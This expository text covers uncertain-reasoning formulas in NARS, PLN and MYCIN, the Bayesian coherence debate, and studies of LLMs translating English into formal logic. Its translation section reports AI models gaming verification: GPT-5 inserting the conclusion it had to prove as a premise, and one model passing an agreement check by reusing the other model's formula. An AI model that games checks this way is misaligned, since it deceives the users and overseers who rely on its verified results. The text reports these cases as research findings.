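The second line includes the frequencies because a negative premise gives no evidence for or against the conclusion. If we replace "robins are birds" with "tigers are birds" at (0, 0.9), the confidence of "tigers are animals" is 0, which is right, since something that isn't a bird may or may not be an animal.

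Induction generalizes from a shared instance. From "robins are animals" (f1, c1) and "robins are birds" (f2, c2), it concludes that birds are animals. Robins count as evidence about birds only to the extent that they are birds and that both premises have support, so w = f2·c1·c2, and

f = f1

c = f2·c1·c2 / (f2·c1·c2 + k)

Abduction works from a shared property. From "birds are animals" (f1, c1) and "robins are animals" (f2, c2), it concludes that robins are birds, with

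f = f2

c = f1·c1·c2 / (f1·c1·c2 + k)

If all the premises are at (1, 0.9), both rules give (1, 0.45). *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that even if the premises approach certainty, the conclusion only approaches (1, 0.5) because it rests on a single unit of evidence.

That ceiling matters because one instance can support foolish generalizations as easily as sensible ones. Robins are just as good evidence that animals are birds, and NAL derives that too, at the same (1, 0.45). NAL relies on later evidence to correct the mistake. A tiger, which is an animal but not a bird, gives "animals are birds" at (0, 0.45), and revision combines the two judgments into (0.5, 0.62). Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *PCRLLM* that NAL often applies every rule that fits a pair of premises, so a user inspecting a running system should expect to find many weak beliefs of this kind.

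The derivation leaves the designer some choices, including the value of k. The ceiling on induction is 1/(1 + k), so raising k from 1 to 2 would lower it from a half to a third. In his doctoral thesis, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, Wang (1995) calls k a "personality parameter" with no best value in general. As k increases, a system relies less on induction and abduction and more on deduction.

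The thesis also has a different formula for deduction, although Wang reached it by much the same method:

f = f1·f2 / (f1 + f2 − f1·f2)

c = c1·c2·(f1 + f2 − f1·f2)

Given "birds are animals" at (1, 0.9) and "tigers are birds" at (0, 0.9), this older formula yields "tigers are animals" at (0, 0.81), a fairly confident denial. Wang knew that such an inference is invalid for sets, but defended it by arguing that "are" in NARS concerns shared properties as well as shared members. The current formula no longer yields this conclusion. The change shows that reasoning from extreme cases doesn't lead to a unique formula, because someone has to decide what should happen in those cases.

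Multiplication is also a choice. Fuzzy logic extends "and" by taking the smallest number, which would keep the conclusion of a chain of premises at (0.9, 0.9) at the same values, however long the chain. Wang prefers multiplication because the four numbers in the premises are independent, meaning that knowing any three gives no information about the fourth.

### Confidence along a chain

With multiplication, confidence falls quickly. Suppose every premise in a chain is at (0.9, 0.9), which is worth nine observations.

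| Deductive steps | Frequency | Confidence | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a premise) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.430 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.254 | 0.3 |

After two inference steps, the conclusion carries less weight than one direct observation. This is a sensible safeguard in a system that repeatedly derives conclusions from earlier ones, because a few direct observations can easily outweigh the result of a long chain.

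However, the size of the drop depends partly on the order of the steps. Take "robins are songbirds" and "songbirds are birds", both at (1, 0.9), and "birds migrate" at (0.5, 0.9). If the system first concludes that robins are birds, it reaches "robins migrate" at (0.5, 0.36). If it first concludes that songbirds migrate, it reaches the same statement at (0.5, 0.18). The premises and the frequency are the same, but the first order gives twice the confidence. Wang acknowledges that order matters and has the system use the more confident answer when it has found both, but a system that runs out of time may have found only one.

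The program may also use a different formula from the one in the book. Xu points out that Wang's book doesn't specify formulas for particular rules about goals, which are events the system wants to bring about. In some past practice, the confidence of a goal derived by deduction was c1·c2. With premises at (0.9, 0.9), that gives 0.81 after one step instead of 0.656. Xu doubts that the functions in existing implementations, including OpenNARS and ONA, are well justified.

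### Penguins that fly

A constructed example shows what the deduction rule can do with reasonable premises. Suppose a system believes that penguins are birds, at (1, 0.9), and that birds fly, at (0.9, 0.9). It concludes that penguins fly, with

f = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

c = 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

No penguin flies, so the frequency should be 0. Both premises are fair summaries of the facts, and the arithmetic is correct.

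Now suppose the system observes ten penguins, none of which flies. Its inherited belief is worth 0.729/0.271, or about 2.69 observations, of which 2.42 are positive. Adding ten negative observations gives

f = 2.42 / 12.69 ≈ 0.19

c = 12.69 / 13.69 ≈ 0.93

This counts each penguin as a full observation. If the induction rule added each penguin instead, using premises with the default confidence of 0.9, each would count as only 0.81 of an observation, and the result would be about (0.22, 0.92).

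The system can correct its mistake quickly, since three full observations are enough to bring the frequency below a half. But the correction is never quite complete, because revision dilutes the inherited evidence without discarding it. After a hundred flightless penguins, the frequency is still about 0.02. An inheritance system of the kind Touretzky and colleagues compared would let the information about penguins override the information about birds. Pooling the two is more cautious if the system has seen only one penguin, which might have been injured. After a hundred, there is no good reason to count the evidence from other birds at all.

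The main problem arises before the first observation, when someone who asks about penguins gets 0.9 with a confidence of 0.729. The confidence would be the same for robins, so it doesn't indicate that penguins might be unusual birds.

### What probability theory leaves open

Probability theory doesn't permit this step without a further assumption. Write P(flies | bird) for the share of birds that fly. The two premises correspond to P(bird | penguin) = 1 and P(flies | bird) = 0.9, and we want P(flies | penguin). Splitting penguins into those that are birds and those that aren't gives

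P(flies | penguin) = P(flies | penguin and bird) · P(bird | penguin) + P(flies | penguin and not bird) · P(not bird | penguin)

The second term is zero because all penguins are birds. That leaves P(flies | penguin and bird), which neither premise specifies. To use 0.9 for it, we have to assume that being a penguin makes no difference to whether a bird flies.

Suppose there are 1,000 birds, of which 900 fly and 50 are penguins. The 100 flightless birds might include all of the penguins or none of them, so P(flies | penguin) can be anything from 0 to 1. The premises set a limit if penguins are common enough. If 500 of the birds were penguins, at least 400 of those penguins would have to fly, since only 100 birds are flightless. But NAL's rule doesn't take into account how common penguins are.

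Wang would object that frequencies in NAL aren't probabilities, and that a rule only has to summarize what its premises provide, leaving any correction to later evidence. He does require the premises to rest on separate evidence, but that doesn't establish whether penguins fly like other birds. The conclusion would still be wrong if two teams gathered the evidence for the two premises independently.

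His reply does not justify using the numbers for prediction. NAL itself uses f and c to estimate how often a statement will hold in the near future, and a user will naturally read "penguins fly (0.9, 0.729)" as a reason to expect a penguin to fly. As a basis for prediction, the rule depends on an assumption about penguins that neither premise states.

### A comparison with Probabilistic Logic Networks

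Ben Goertzel and colleagues designed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) to keep some of the character of NARS within probability theory. PLN also gives each statement two numbers, an estimated probability, called its strength, and a confidence. Unlike NARS, it gives them to terms as well. The strength of "bird" is the chance that something picked at random from the relevant context is a bird.

PLN's standard deduction rule for "A is B, B is C, so A is C" is

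sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)·(sC − sB·sBC) / (1 − sB)

where sAB is the strength of "A is B" and sB is the strength of the term B. The first part covers the As that are Bs, and the second covers the rest, for which the rule uses the rate of C among things that aren't B. Its stated assumption is that A and C are independent within B. For penguins, sAB is 1, so the second part vanishes and the answer is 0.9 again. PLN makes the same mistake as NAL here, but its documentation names the assumption responsible.

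In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, Goertzel (2024) compared the two sets of formulas when PLN knows very little about its terms. He argued informally that the parts of PLN's formulas containing term probabilities then lose their influence, leaving sAB·sBC for deduction and similar products for the other rules. He took the confidence of each PLN conclusion to be the product of its premises' confidences. He then compared the systems by power, which he defines as frequency (or strength) times confidence.

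His worked examples came out as follows:

| Rule | Premises | Power in PLN | Power in NARS (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.9) | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Induction | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.9) | 0.302 | 0.301 |
| Abduction | (0.5, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.084 | 0.118 |

A second version of PLN's deduction rule, which treats concepts as circles in a space of features, gave 0.232. Goertzel concludes that the systems often give similar results when term probabilities are very uncertain, though they aren't equivalent.

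The agreement is weaker than it looks. For deduction, Goertzel uses the formula from Wang's 1995 thesis, in which power (frequency times confidence) always equals f1·f2·c1·c2, so the match follows from algebra. In his example, the current formula gives a frequency of 0.42 and a confidence of 0.302, for a power of only 0.127. For induction, the match depends on setting k to 0.5. With the usual k = 1, the power in NARS drops from 0.301 to 0.201.

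Power is also a strange measure to compare if you have to rely on the answer, because very different statements can have the same power. A statement at (1, 0.3) has little evidence behind it, all of it favourable, and a statement at (0.3, 1) would have unlimited evidence, most of it unfavourable, but both have a power of 0.3. Goertzel himself says that the resemblance appears in the product, not in either number alone.

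Goertzel expects the two systems to disagree sharply when PLN's term probabilities are known, especially in induction and abduction, where PLN relies on Bayes' theorem. Suppose a context contains 1,000 things, including 500 animals, 100 birds and 10 robins. From "robins are animals" and "robins are birds", NAL concludes that animals are birds with a frequency of 1 and a confidence below a half. PLN uses Bayes' theorem to calculate that 2% of the animals are robins, then applies its deduction rule and gets a strength of about 0.11. The true share is 0.2. PLN comes much closer because it uses the class sizes, but somebody has to supply them, and Goertzel admits that they vary with the context. For example, "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but not in cosmic physics.

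Goertzel used informal arguments and small calculations, and listed simulations and tests on practical problems as future work. He didn't compare either system's conclusions with the facts. Two systems may give the same number because they share an assumption, as they do for penguins. Goertzel raises this possibility when he suggests that NARS may rely on hidden assumptions similar to independence.

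### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules obtained from doctors. Doctors couldn't supply all the probabilities that a full Bayesian calculation needs, so each rule had a certainty factor instead, a number from −1 (the conclusion is certainly false) to 1 (it is certainly true).

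When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them into

x + y − x·y

so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. Along a chain it multiplied, so a rule with a factor of 0.7 whose condition had a certainty of 0.8 contributed 0.56. These are the same two operations that Wang later used for "or" and "and".

MYCIN did well in an evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. For each of ten patients with meningitis, they collected ten treatment plans: one from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, three from doctors at earlier stages of training (the most junior was a medical student), and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged the plans without knowing who had written them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared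 with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. With 80 ratings each, MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them.

Under the original definition of certainty factors, a positive factor measured what fraction of the remaining doubt the evidence removed. J. Barclay Adams pointed out in 1976 that this can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one infection from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes half the doubt, for a factor of 0.5. If it raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes three quarters, for a factor of 0.75. MYCIN would rank the second infection higher although it is less probable.

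In 1986, David Heckerman showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with MYCIN's rule for combining them, and he found a definition that fits the rule. It uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For supporting evidence, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to λ = 2.5, and 0.5 to λ = 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8, the value MYCIN's rule also gives.

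But multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN's designers had hoped to avoid the strong assumptions of a simple Bayesian program, but Heckerman found such assumptions in their combining rule. Suppose one rule uses fever and another uses sweating, and in these patients the two always occur together. The sweating adds no evidence, so the factor should stay at 0.6, but MYCIN would still raise it to 0.8. Independence when the hypothesis is false is an especially hard condition to meet in diagnosis, because "not this disease" covers all the other diseases, each with symptoms that tend to occur together.

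MYCIN could give good advice anyway because the advice didn't depend closely on the numbers. One antibiotic often covers several bacteria, so a treatment can be right even when the program's probabilities for those bacteria are wrong. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper later tested this by rounding the factors to coarser and coarser scales, and found the recommended treatments changed little until the scale was very coarse.

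Yu and colleagues evaluated the whole program, including the doctors' knowledge and the procedure for choosing drugs. Their result is good evidence that MYCIN could recommend treatment for meningitis, but very weak evidence for the combining rule, x + y − x·y. This mattered in practice when Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and offered the remaining engine, EMYCIN, for building programs in other fields. People used it to interpret lung-function tests and to advise engineers on structural analysis. EMYCIN kept the combining rule, but the meningitis results could not show whether the evidence in these fields was independent, or whether the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 might change a decision there.

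Likewise, if a NARS application performs well, that is a reason to use it for the same work. But NAL's deduction formula still gives wrong results for exceptions such as penguins, and a new application may involve more such exceptions.

### The dispute over coherence

Many probabilists would blame all these troubles on inventing rules for uncertainty instead of using the rules of probability. They require a reasoner's degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability, a requirement called coherence. The best-known defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

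Suppose an engine gives a probability of 0.7 to "Tweety flies" and 0.5 to "Tweety doesn't fly", and treats those numbers as fair prices. It will pay $70 for a ticket that returns $100 if Tweety flies, and $50 for a ticket that returns $100 if he doesn't. The two tickets cost $120 and exactly one will pay out, so the engine loses $20 whether or not Tweety flies. An engine can be led into a set of bets that guarantees a loss exactly when its beliefs are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability.

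Bayesian networks make it practical to keep probabilities coherent. Twenty yes-or-no questions have over a million possible combinations of answers, and a full probability distribution needs a number for each. A Bayesian network lists only the direct influences on each question. If no question has more than three direct influences, 160 numbers are enough to define a single distribution that can't contradict itself.

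A coherent network can still be wrong about penguins. If its designer draws an arrow from "penguin" to "bird" and another from "bird" to "flies", but none from "penguin" to "flies", the network gives penguins the same probability of flying as other birds, 0.9. This is the same mistake that NAL makes, but the network has the advantage that anyone who looks at the diagram can see that an arrow is missing. Adding the arrow creates a separate entry in the "flies" table for birds that are penguins, and the designer has to decide what to write there.

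Both sides accept Bayes' theorem. Kyburg (2015) observes in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* that even the founders of classical statistics, who rejected the Bayesian approach as a general method, had no objection to using the theorem when its conditions were met. The main condition is that we know a joint distribution that supports the inference, and the dispute is about what to do when we don't.

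Wang accepts that an incoherent system may face a sure loss, but replies that the Dutch book argument shows only that coherence is desirable, not that a reasoner can always achieve it. When a new report arrives, a coherent system has to adjust every belief that the report affects. A system with limited time can't do that, so at any moment only some of those beliefs will reflect the report. Each belief in NARS rests on its own body of evidence, and the system reconciles two conflicting beliefs when it comes across them.

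He also objects to the Bayesian system's starting point, the prior, which is a full set of probabilities held before the evidence comes in. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* argues that knowledge left out of the prior is often impossible to add afterwards. A system can learn something by Bayes' theorem only if it can express it as a definite statement that is already in its vocabulary and has a probability above zero. A network with no node for "penguin" can't use the fact that Tweety is one until somebody rebuilds it, whereas NARS can accept new terms.

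In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) repeats his complaint that a single probability carries too little information for a system to revise it when opinions conflict. Suppose a system gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and a second source gives it 0.6. Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' theorem to uncertain evidence, lets the system replace 0.9 with 0.6, but Wang points out that this doesn't weigh the two beliefs against each other.

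The complaint doesn't apply to a statistician who keeps a whole distribution over the unknown frequency. Statisticians usually update such a distribution by adding the new positive and negative cases to the old ones, and NAL's revision rule does the same. A probabilist therefore has less reason to reject revision than any other part of NAL, as long as the cases are comparable and nobody counts them twice.

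Wang's argument gives less support to the deduction rule. A shortage of time and knowledge may explain why a system has to guess about penguins before it has seen any, but not why it should be as confident in that guess as in one about robins, or why it shouldn't record its assumption that penguins are ordinary birds. Such a record would take little memory, and a user could check it without understanding the formulas.

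Wang accepts that Bayesian methods are a better choice than NARS when a system has enough resources for the calculation and its background knowledge won't need revising. A hospital treating a familiar disease, with good records of thousands of patients, may come close to meeting these conditions. In the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease, the same hospital has no reliable prior, and its doctors will reason from similar diseases much as NAL reasons from birds to penguins. At each step, they should ask whether the new disease might be an exception.

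## Checking that formal statements say what was meant

Even a sound rule gives wrong answers when its starting statements misstate the problem. Before an engine can reason about a patient's notes or an insurance policy, a person or, increasingly, an LLM has to translate the text into formal statements. The engine can't catch mistakes in this translation because it has only the formal statements, not what their writer meant by them.

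### From English to Narsese

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, an April 2026 paper by Mina Gabriel and Pei Wang, presents a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems. Each problem has premises and a claim in English, and the claim is labeled True if the premises support it, False if they contradict it, and Uncertain if they do neither. In one problem, the premises are that Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and that anyone who does both is artistic. The claim is that Jasiah is not innovative. The premises neither support nor contradict this, so the label is Uncertain.

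A problem goes through these steps:

1. It starts with an English text and a version in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". Both follow the style of an older benchmark, ProverQA, whose makers combined an LLM's wording with a theorem prover's checks.
2. A compiler, which is a program with fixed translation rules, rewrites the formulas in Narsese.
3. ONA reads the premises, runs for a fixed 20 cycles and then receives the claim as a question.
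4. A frequency of 0.50 or more in ONA's answer counts as True, 0.05 or less as False, and anything in between as Uncertain. No answer also counts as Uncertain.
5. Gabriel and Wang keep the problem only if the result matches the expected label.

The compiler doesn't always preserve the meaning of a formula. These are four of its translations in words:

| Original | Rules in Narsese | Same meaning? |
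|---|---|---|
| If A, then B and C | If A, then B. If A, then C. | Yes |
| If A or B, then C | If A, then C. If B, then C. | Yes |
| If A, then B or C | If A, then B. If A, then C. | No |
| If exactly one of A and B, then C | If A, then not B. If B, then not A. If A, then C. If B, then C. | No |

"B and C" and "B or C" compile to identical rules, so a reader can't tell from the Narsese which one the original used. Suppose a certain rash means that a patient has measles or rubella, and Ann has the rash. From the compiled rules, ONA can conclude both that Ann has measles and that she has rubella, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81 if the premises have the usual confidence of 0.9. If you ask whether she has measles, the right answer is Uncertain, but ONA's answer counts as True.

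The paper acknowledges that this translation strengthens the original. The translation of "exactly one" does too, because the original leaves open whether A and B can both hold, and the Narsese rules that out. Narsese has a connective for "at least one holds", which *DriftScript* lists, so the notation doesn't require splitting the "or". Gabriel and Wang say they strengthened some expressions to fit patterns ONA can execute, and they don't claim that the compiler works for first-order logic in general.

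Composite conclusions cause a different problem. If the compiler can't turn the whole conclusion into a single question, it uses only the first simple part it finds. For example, it might reduce "Ann has measles and is contagious" to "Ann has measles". If Ann has measles but isn't contagious, the conclusion is false, but the answer to the question is True.

The cut-offs, which ignore confidence, also change what an answer means. When NARS pooled the evidence about Nixon, "Nixon is a pacifist" had a frequency of 0.5, which this scheme labels True. It would also label "Nixon is not a pacifist" True, because negation turns a frequency of f into 1 − f. False is much harder to reach. The system that inherited "penguins fly" from its beliefs about birds would have to see 46 flightless penguins, each counted as a full observation, before it answered False.

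### Why the benchmark can't show an error rate

ONA gets all 1,000 problems right under this procedure because Gabriel and Wang removed the ones it got wrong. Calculating an error rate requires the number they removed, which the paper doesn't give. The procedure succeeded on about 95% of the problems they tried if they discarded 50, but only about 17% if they discarded 5,000, and the released set could look the same either way. Even with that number, you would have to know why each problem failed, since the compiler, the cut-offs, the 20 cycles and the engine's own rules can all produce a wrong label.

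The filter also lets some bad translations through. Suppose Ann's problem has another premise, that she doesn't have measles, and the claim is that she has rubella. The correct label is now True. The compiled rules also give True, but only because they treat anyone with the rash as having rubella. They still support the false conclusion that she has measles, but that isn't the claim being tested. The paper argues that running a program that is too strong will expose the error, but it does so only when the error changes the label.

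Problems labelled Uncertain are the easiest to pass by accident. You could delete or reverse the rule about artistic people in Jasiah's problem, and ONA would still return no answer on whether he is innovative. A missing answer counts as Uncertain, so the damaged problem would stay in the set.

The benchmark is still useful. Gabriel and Wang intend it mainly for testing whether an LLM can write Narsese that an engine can run, and examples that run help with that. They say the filtering improves reliability but limits generality.

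### The light and the button

A person writing Narsese by hand can make a similar mistake with a single negation sign. Each goal in NARS has a frequency and confidence, which measure how strongly the system wants the event to happen. Programmers have often told the system to avoid something by making its negation a goal, so "avoid being hurt" becomes the goal "not hurt". In July 2026, Xu showed what can go wrong, using these premises:

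- If the light is on, pressing the button leads to being hurt, at (0.7, 0.99).
- Pressing the button leads to not being hurt, at (0.9, 0.99).
- The goal is "not hurt", at (1, 0.99).

The two beliefs are compatible. Suppose someone presses the button 700 times, 100 of them with the light on, and is hurt 70 times, always with the light on. Then 70% of the presses with the light on hurt, but 90% of all presses don't. A sensible person would leave the button alone, since pressing it is dangerous when the light is on and pointless when it is off.

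The system reasons differently:

1. It wants "not hurt".
2. It believes that pressing usually leads to "not hurt".
3. If an action leads to something the system wants, the action becomes a goal too. Pressing therefore becomes a goal with a frequency of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
4. The light comes on. Pressing now usually leads to being hurt, which is a reason against pressing, with a frequency of 0.7.
5. The reason for pressing is stronger than the reason against it, so the system may press the button even with the light on.

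Each step is correct if "not hurt" is an event to pursue, like getting food, but that isn't what the programmer meant. Most evenings you spend watching television end without a burglary, and you don't want to be burgled, but this gives you no reason to watch television.

Xu traces the confusion to the definition of a goal. In NAL, the goal G means "G leads to the desired state". A negation could apply to G, giving "the absence of G leads to the desired state", or to the desired state, giving "G leads to the opposite of the desired state". Only the second reading expresses avoidance, and NAL had not defined the opposite of the desired state.

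Xu therefore defines it and adds a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, which marks an event to avoid. An action that leads to an anti-goal becomes an anti-goal too. If "hurt" is an anti-goal, the belief about the light becomes a reason not to press.

Sometimes avoiding harm does require action, such as turning on a fan to stop a machine overheating. Xu introduces an operation called "prevent" for these cases, which turns the anti-goal "overheating" into the goal "prevent overheating". To learn that the fan prevents overheating, the system needs evidence that the machine stays cool with the fan on and that it overheats with the fan off. The button premises lack the equivalent of the second piece of evidence, which would be that leaving the button alone gets you hurt.

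The new notation doesn't remove the old derivation by itself. NAL treats "pressing leads to not being hurt" at (0.9, 0.99) as equivalent to "pressing leads to being hurt" at (0.1, 0.99). Combined with the anti-goal "hurt" at (1, 0.99), this makes pressing an anti-goal with

f = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

c = 0.1 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.098

Xu also has a rule that converts an anti-goal into a goal by swapping its positive and negative evidence. Here it produces a goal to press at (0.9, 0.098), which is very weak, with evidence equivalent to about a tenth of an observation. Under the older practice of multiplying only the two confidences, the goal would be at (0.9, 0.98), and the paradox would return in full. The repair therefore depends on the confidence formula as well as on anti-goals.

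Xu ran four small case studies:

| When the light is on | Instruction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | Goal: food | Press |
| Pressing hurts | Anti-goal: hurt | Don't press |
| Not pressing hurts | Anti-goal: hurt | Press |
| Not pressing brings food | Goal: food | Don't press |

In each case, a minimal system tried pressing and not pressing for 80 cycles, then acted on its own conclusions for another 80. It made the right decision all four times. These results show that the rules can distinguish the four situations. They are weaker evidence about the paradox, because in Xu's presentation the relations the system ends up relying on all have a frequency of 1, and none of the cases recreates the conflict between 0.7 and 0.9. The system also can't detect whether its user chose the right kind of sentence, so someone who enters a goal when they mean an anti-goal will still get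 the wrong behaviour.

### How often LLMs mistranslate

The simplest mistakes are almost clerical. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions an LLM translating the same word as "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. A logic program treats these as two unrelated properties. An LLM may also drop "for all" or invent a premise.

Software can easily check whether a formula is well formed, but a well-formed formula may still have the wrong meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 90% of LLM translations into temporal logic were well formed, while between 44% and 86% had the right meaning, depending on how the system handled ambiguity. For translations into PDDL, a planning language, 96% were well formed but only 25% to 34% were right.

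Published error rates also depend on whether the answer key is correct. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed reference formulas from two widely used sets of English sentences paired with formulas, and found about 42% wrong in each set. After they corrected the 275 entries from FOLIO, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three LLMs they tested, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, so many of its apparent mistakes had been errors in the key. The other two LLMs scored 58.5% and 61.5% against the corrected key.

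Translation is much more accurate on some tasks. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), an expert found 207 of 209 sampled translations correct. No single error rate applies to all tasks, so a user has to measure the rate on the kind of text the engine will receive.

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language whose software checks proofs, and then prove the answers. When the models did both jobs in one pass, the software accepted 87% to 99% of their output. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max", meaning one that he created, as a design that Max adores, and then gave the wrong answer. An LLM that the researchers used as a judge missed the error.

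In these one-pass runs, the judge found that 95 of 124 wrong answers had faithful translations, so translation wasn't the main source of error. When Kim and colleagues made the models finalize their premises before starting the proof, GPT-5 added new premises 107 times in 909 runs. Most often, the new premise was the conclusion it had to prove.

### Translating back

The easiest check is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. For Ann's rash, the Narsese rules would translate to "anyone with this rash has measles and rubella", and a doctor would see the mistake at once.

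In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automated the comparison for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. An LLM translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a program tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at the first attempt. When a rule failed, an LLM tried to identify and repair the faulty step. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86% when the same model handled every LLM step.

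This version of the check would miss the mistake about Ann. The first formula contains "measles and rubella", the English version repeats it, and the second formula matches the first. Amrollahi and colleagues note that the check would also miss a condition that the first translation leaves out, because no later step can restore it. As a partial remedy, they used another language model to compare the original English with the English produced from the first formula. Among the rules that passed the check, it classed about 16% as unrelated or contradictory to the original, compared with 29% of those that failed. The authors warn that this model is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is only a rough indication.

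### Comparing independent translations

A second translation made from the original text, without reference to the first, can reveal an omission that translating back preserves. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as age limits. One LLM wrote a formal specification, another wrote a program from the same text, and software tested whether the two agreed. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, they agreed on 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. With a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, they agreed on only 34.4%.

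The newer models aren't necessarily worse translators. Maji had one model translate literally and the other infer what the doctors intended, so some disagreement was built in. A disagreement doesn't show which translation is wrong, or whether either is. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one, so two careful translators may choose differently.

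Agreement between two LLMs doesn't guarantee that a formal statement is faithful either. LLMs trained on much the same text may misread a sentence in the same way, and they may not work independently. In one of Maji's runs, the second model passed by calling the first model's formula instead of writing its own.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) makes the check more independent by replacing the second LLM with a hand-built grammar of English. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a program accepts the LLM's formula if it is equivalent to one of them. Clark and Katz then let a logic program answer a question only if every formula involved had passed. On three standard sets of artificial problems, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions.

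The grammar can still accept a reading that no speaker would intend, so a formula can match an accepted reading without expressing what the writer meant. For sentences like "some bird doesn't fly", it allowed the reading "no bird flies", because it lets the negation apply to the whole sentence.

### Testing with known answers

The remaining check is to run the formal statements on cases where people already know the right answer. Unlike the other two, it tests what follows from the statements, which a domain expert can judge without reading any logic.

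Whether testing exposes an error depends heavily on the cases chosen. To expose the faulty rules, a tester can state only that Ann has the rash and ask about measles, where the expected answer is "can't tell". The rules will pass if the tester also rules out measles and asks about rubella instead. A tester would catch Xu's problem by leaving the light off and checking that the system does nothing. People tend to write tests in which something should happen, so they easily forget cases like these.

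Known answers can also be wrong, as the errors in FOLIO show, and a failed test doesn't show which formula to fix. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, had an LLM translate an insurer's travel policy into logic, and their system then decided 72.94% of test claims correctly. They then compared each rule of the policy with its formula, without looking at the test claims. They found missing clauses, missing properties and ambiguous definitions, and correcting these raised the accuracy to 87.17%. They made the corrections themselves, so the result doesn't show how well an insurer's own staff would do.

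Such reading is slow, and an LLM can help choose where to start. Brunello and colleagues used one to flag suspicious formulas for human review. They estimated that people could bring a dataset to 90% accuracy by reviewing fewer than 20% of its entries, whereas without guidance they would have to review over 76%. The remaining errors would be in formulas that nobody had read. An LLM's approval is weak evidence that those formulas are correct. On a set of long sentences that Clark and Katz designed to be difficult, the best of their three small LLM judges accepted half of the wrong formulas.

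## Checking which evidence was used, repeated or missed

Even if its statements are faithful and its rules are sound, an engine can still count one report twice or fail to process another that would have changed its answer. The frequency and confidence of the result won't reveal either mistake because, as Wang notes in the draft of his book, a system can reach the same two values in infinitely many ways. A checker therefore needs a record of the evidence used to form the belief.

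### One report, counted twice

Suppose a birdwatcher's report that swans fly enters the system with a confidence of 0.90. With k = 1, that makes it worth w = 0.90/0.10 = 9 observations. Revision adds amounts of evidence, so if the system counts the report a second time, w rises to 18 and

c = 18/19 ≈ 0.947

A third count makes it 27/28, or about 0.964. The frequency doesn't move, and nobody has looked at another swan.

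NARS could count the same report more than once even if nobody entered it twice. After it pools two beliefs, it keeps the originals, because each is still a fair summary of its own evidence. The pooled belief then sits in memory beside them, and all three are about the same statement. If the system pooled them repeatedly, its confidence in the statement could rise towards 1 on the evidence of a single report.

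NARS prevents the same evidence from being counted twice by giving each input sentence an identifier. A conclusion's evidential base lists the identifiers of the inputs it came from, so a belief derived from reports 1 and 2 has the base {1, 2}. NARS can pool two beliefs, or derive a new one from them, only if their bases share no identifier. Hammer and Lofthouse describe the same check in *OpenNARS for Applications*, their paper on ONA, the version built for practical use.

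This safeguard sometimes makes the system ignore evidence it has. Suppose there are three reports about swans, each containing nine observations. One belief rests on reports 1 and 2, another on reports 2 and 3. Together they cover 27 observations, but both include report 2, so NARS can't pool them. It keeps the one with higher confidence, which leaves it with 18. It can't subtract report 2 from one side either, because the evidential base doesn't record how much each report contributed. Wang replies that the system can still reach 27 by pooling the belief based on reports 1 and 2 with report 3 itself. That works if report 3 is still in memory and the system happens to bring the two together.

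### When the list is full

Evidential bases also have a maximum length, because NARS must finish every inference step in a fixed amount of time and couldn't do that if it had to compare ever longer lists. When a merged base exceeds the limit, the system drops some identifiers. Wang admits that revision may then pool beliefs that share evidence, but he expects this only when the shared input lies many generations back.

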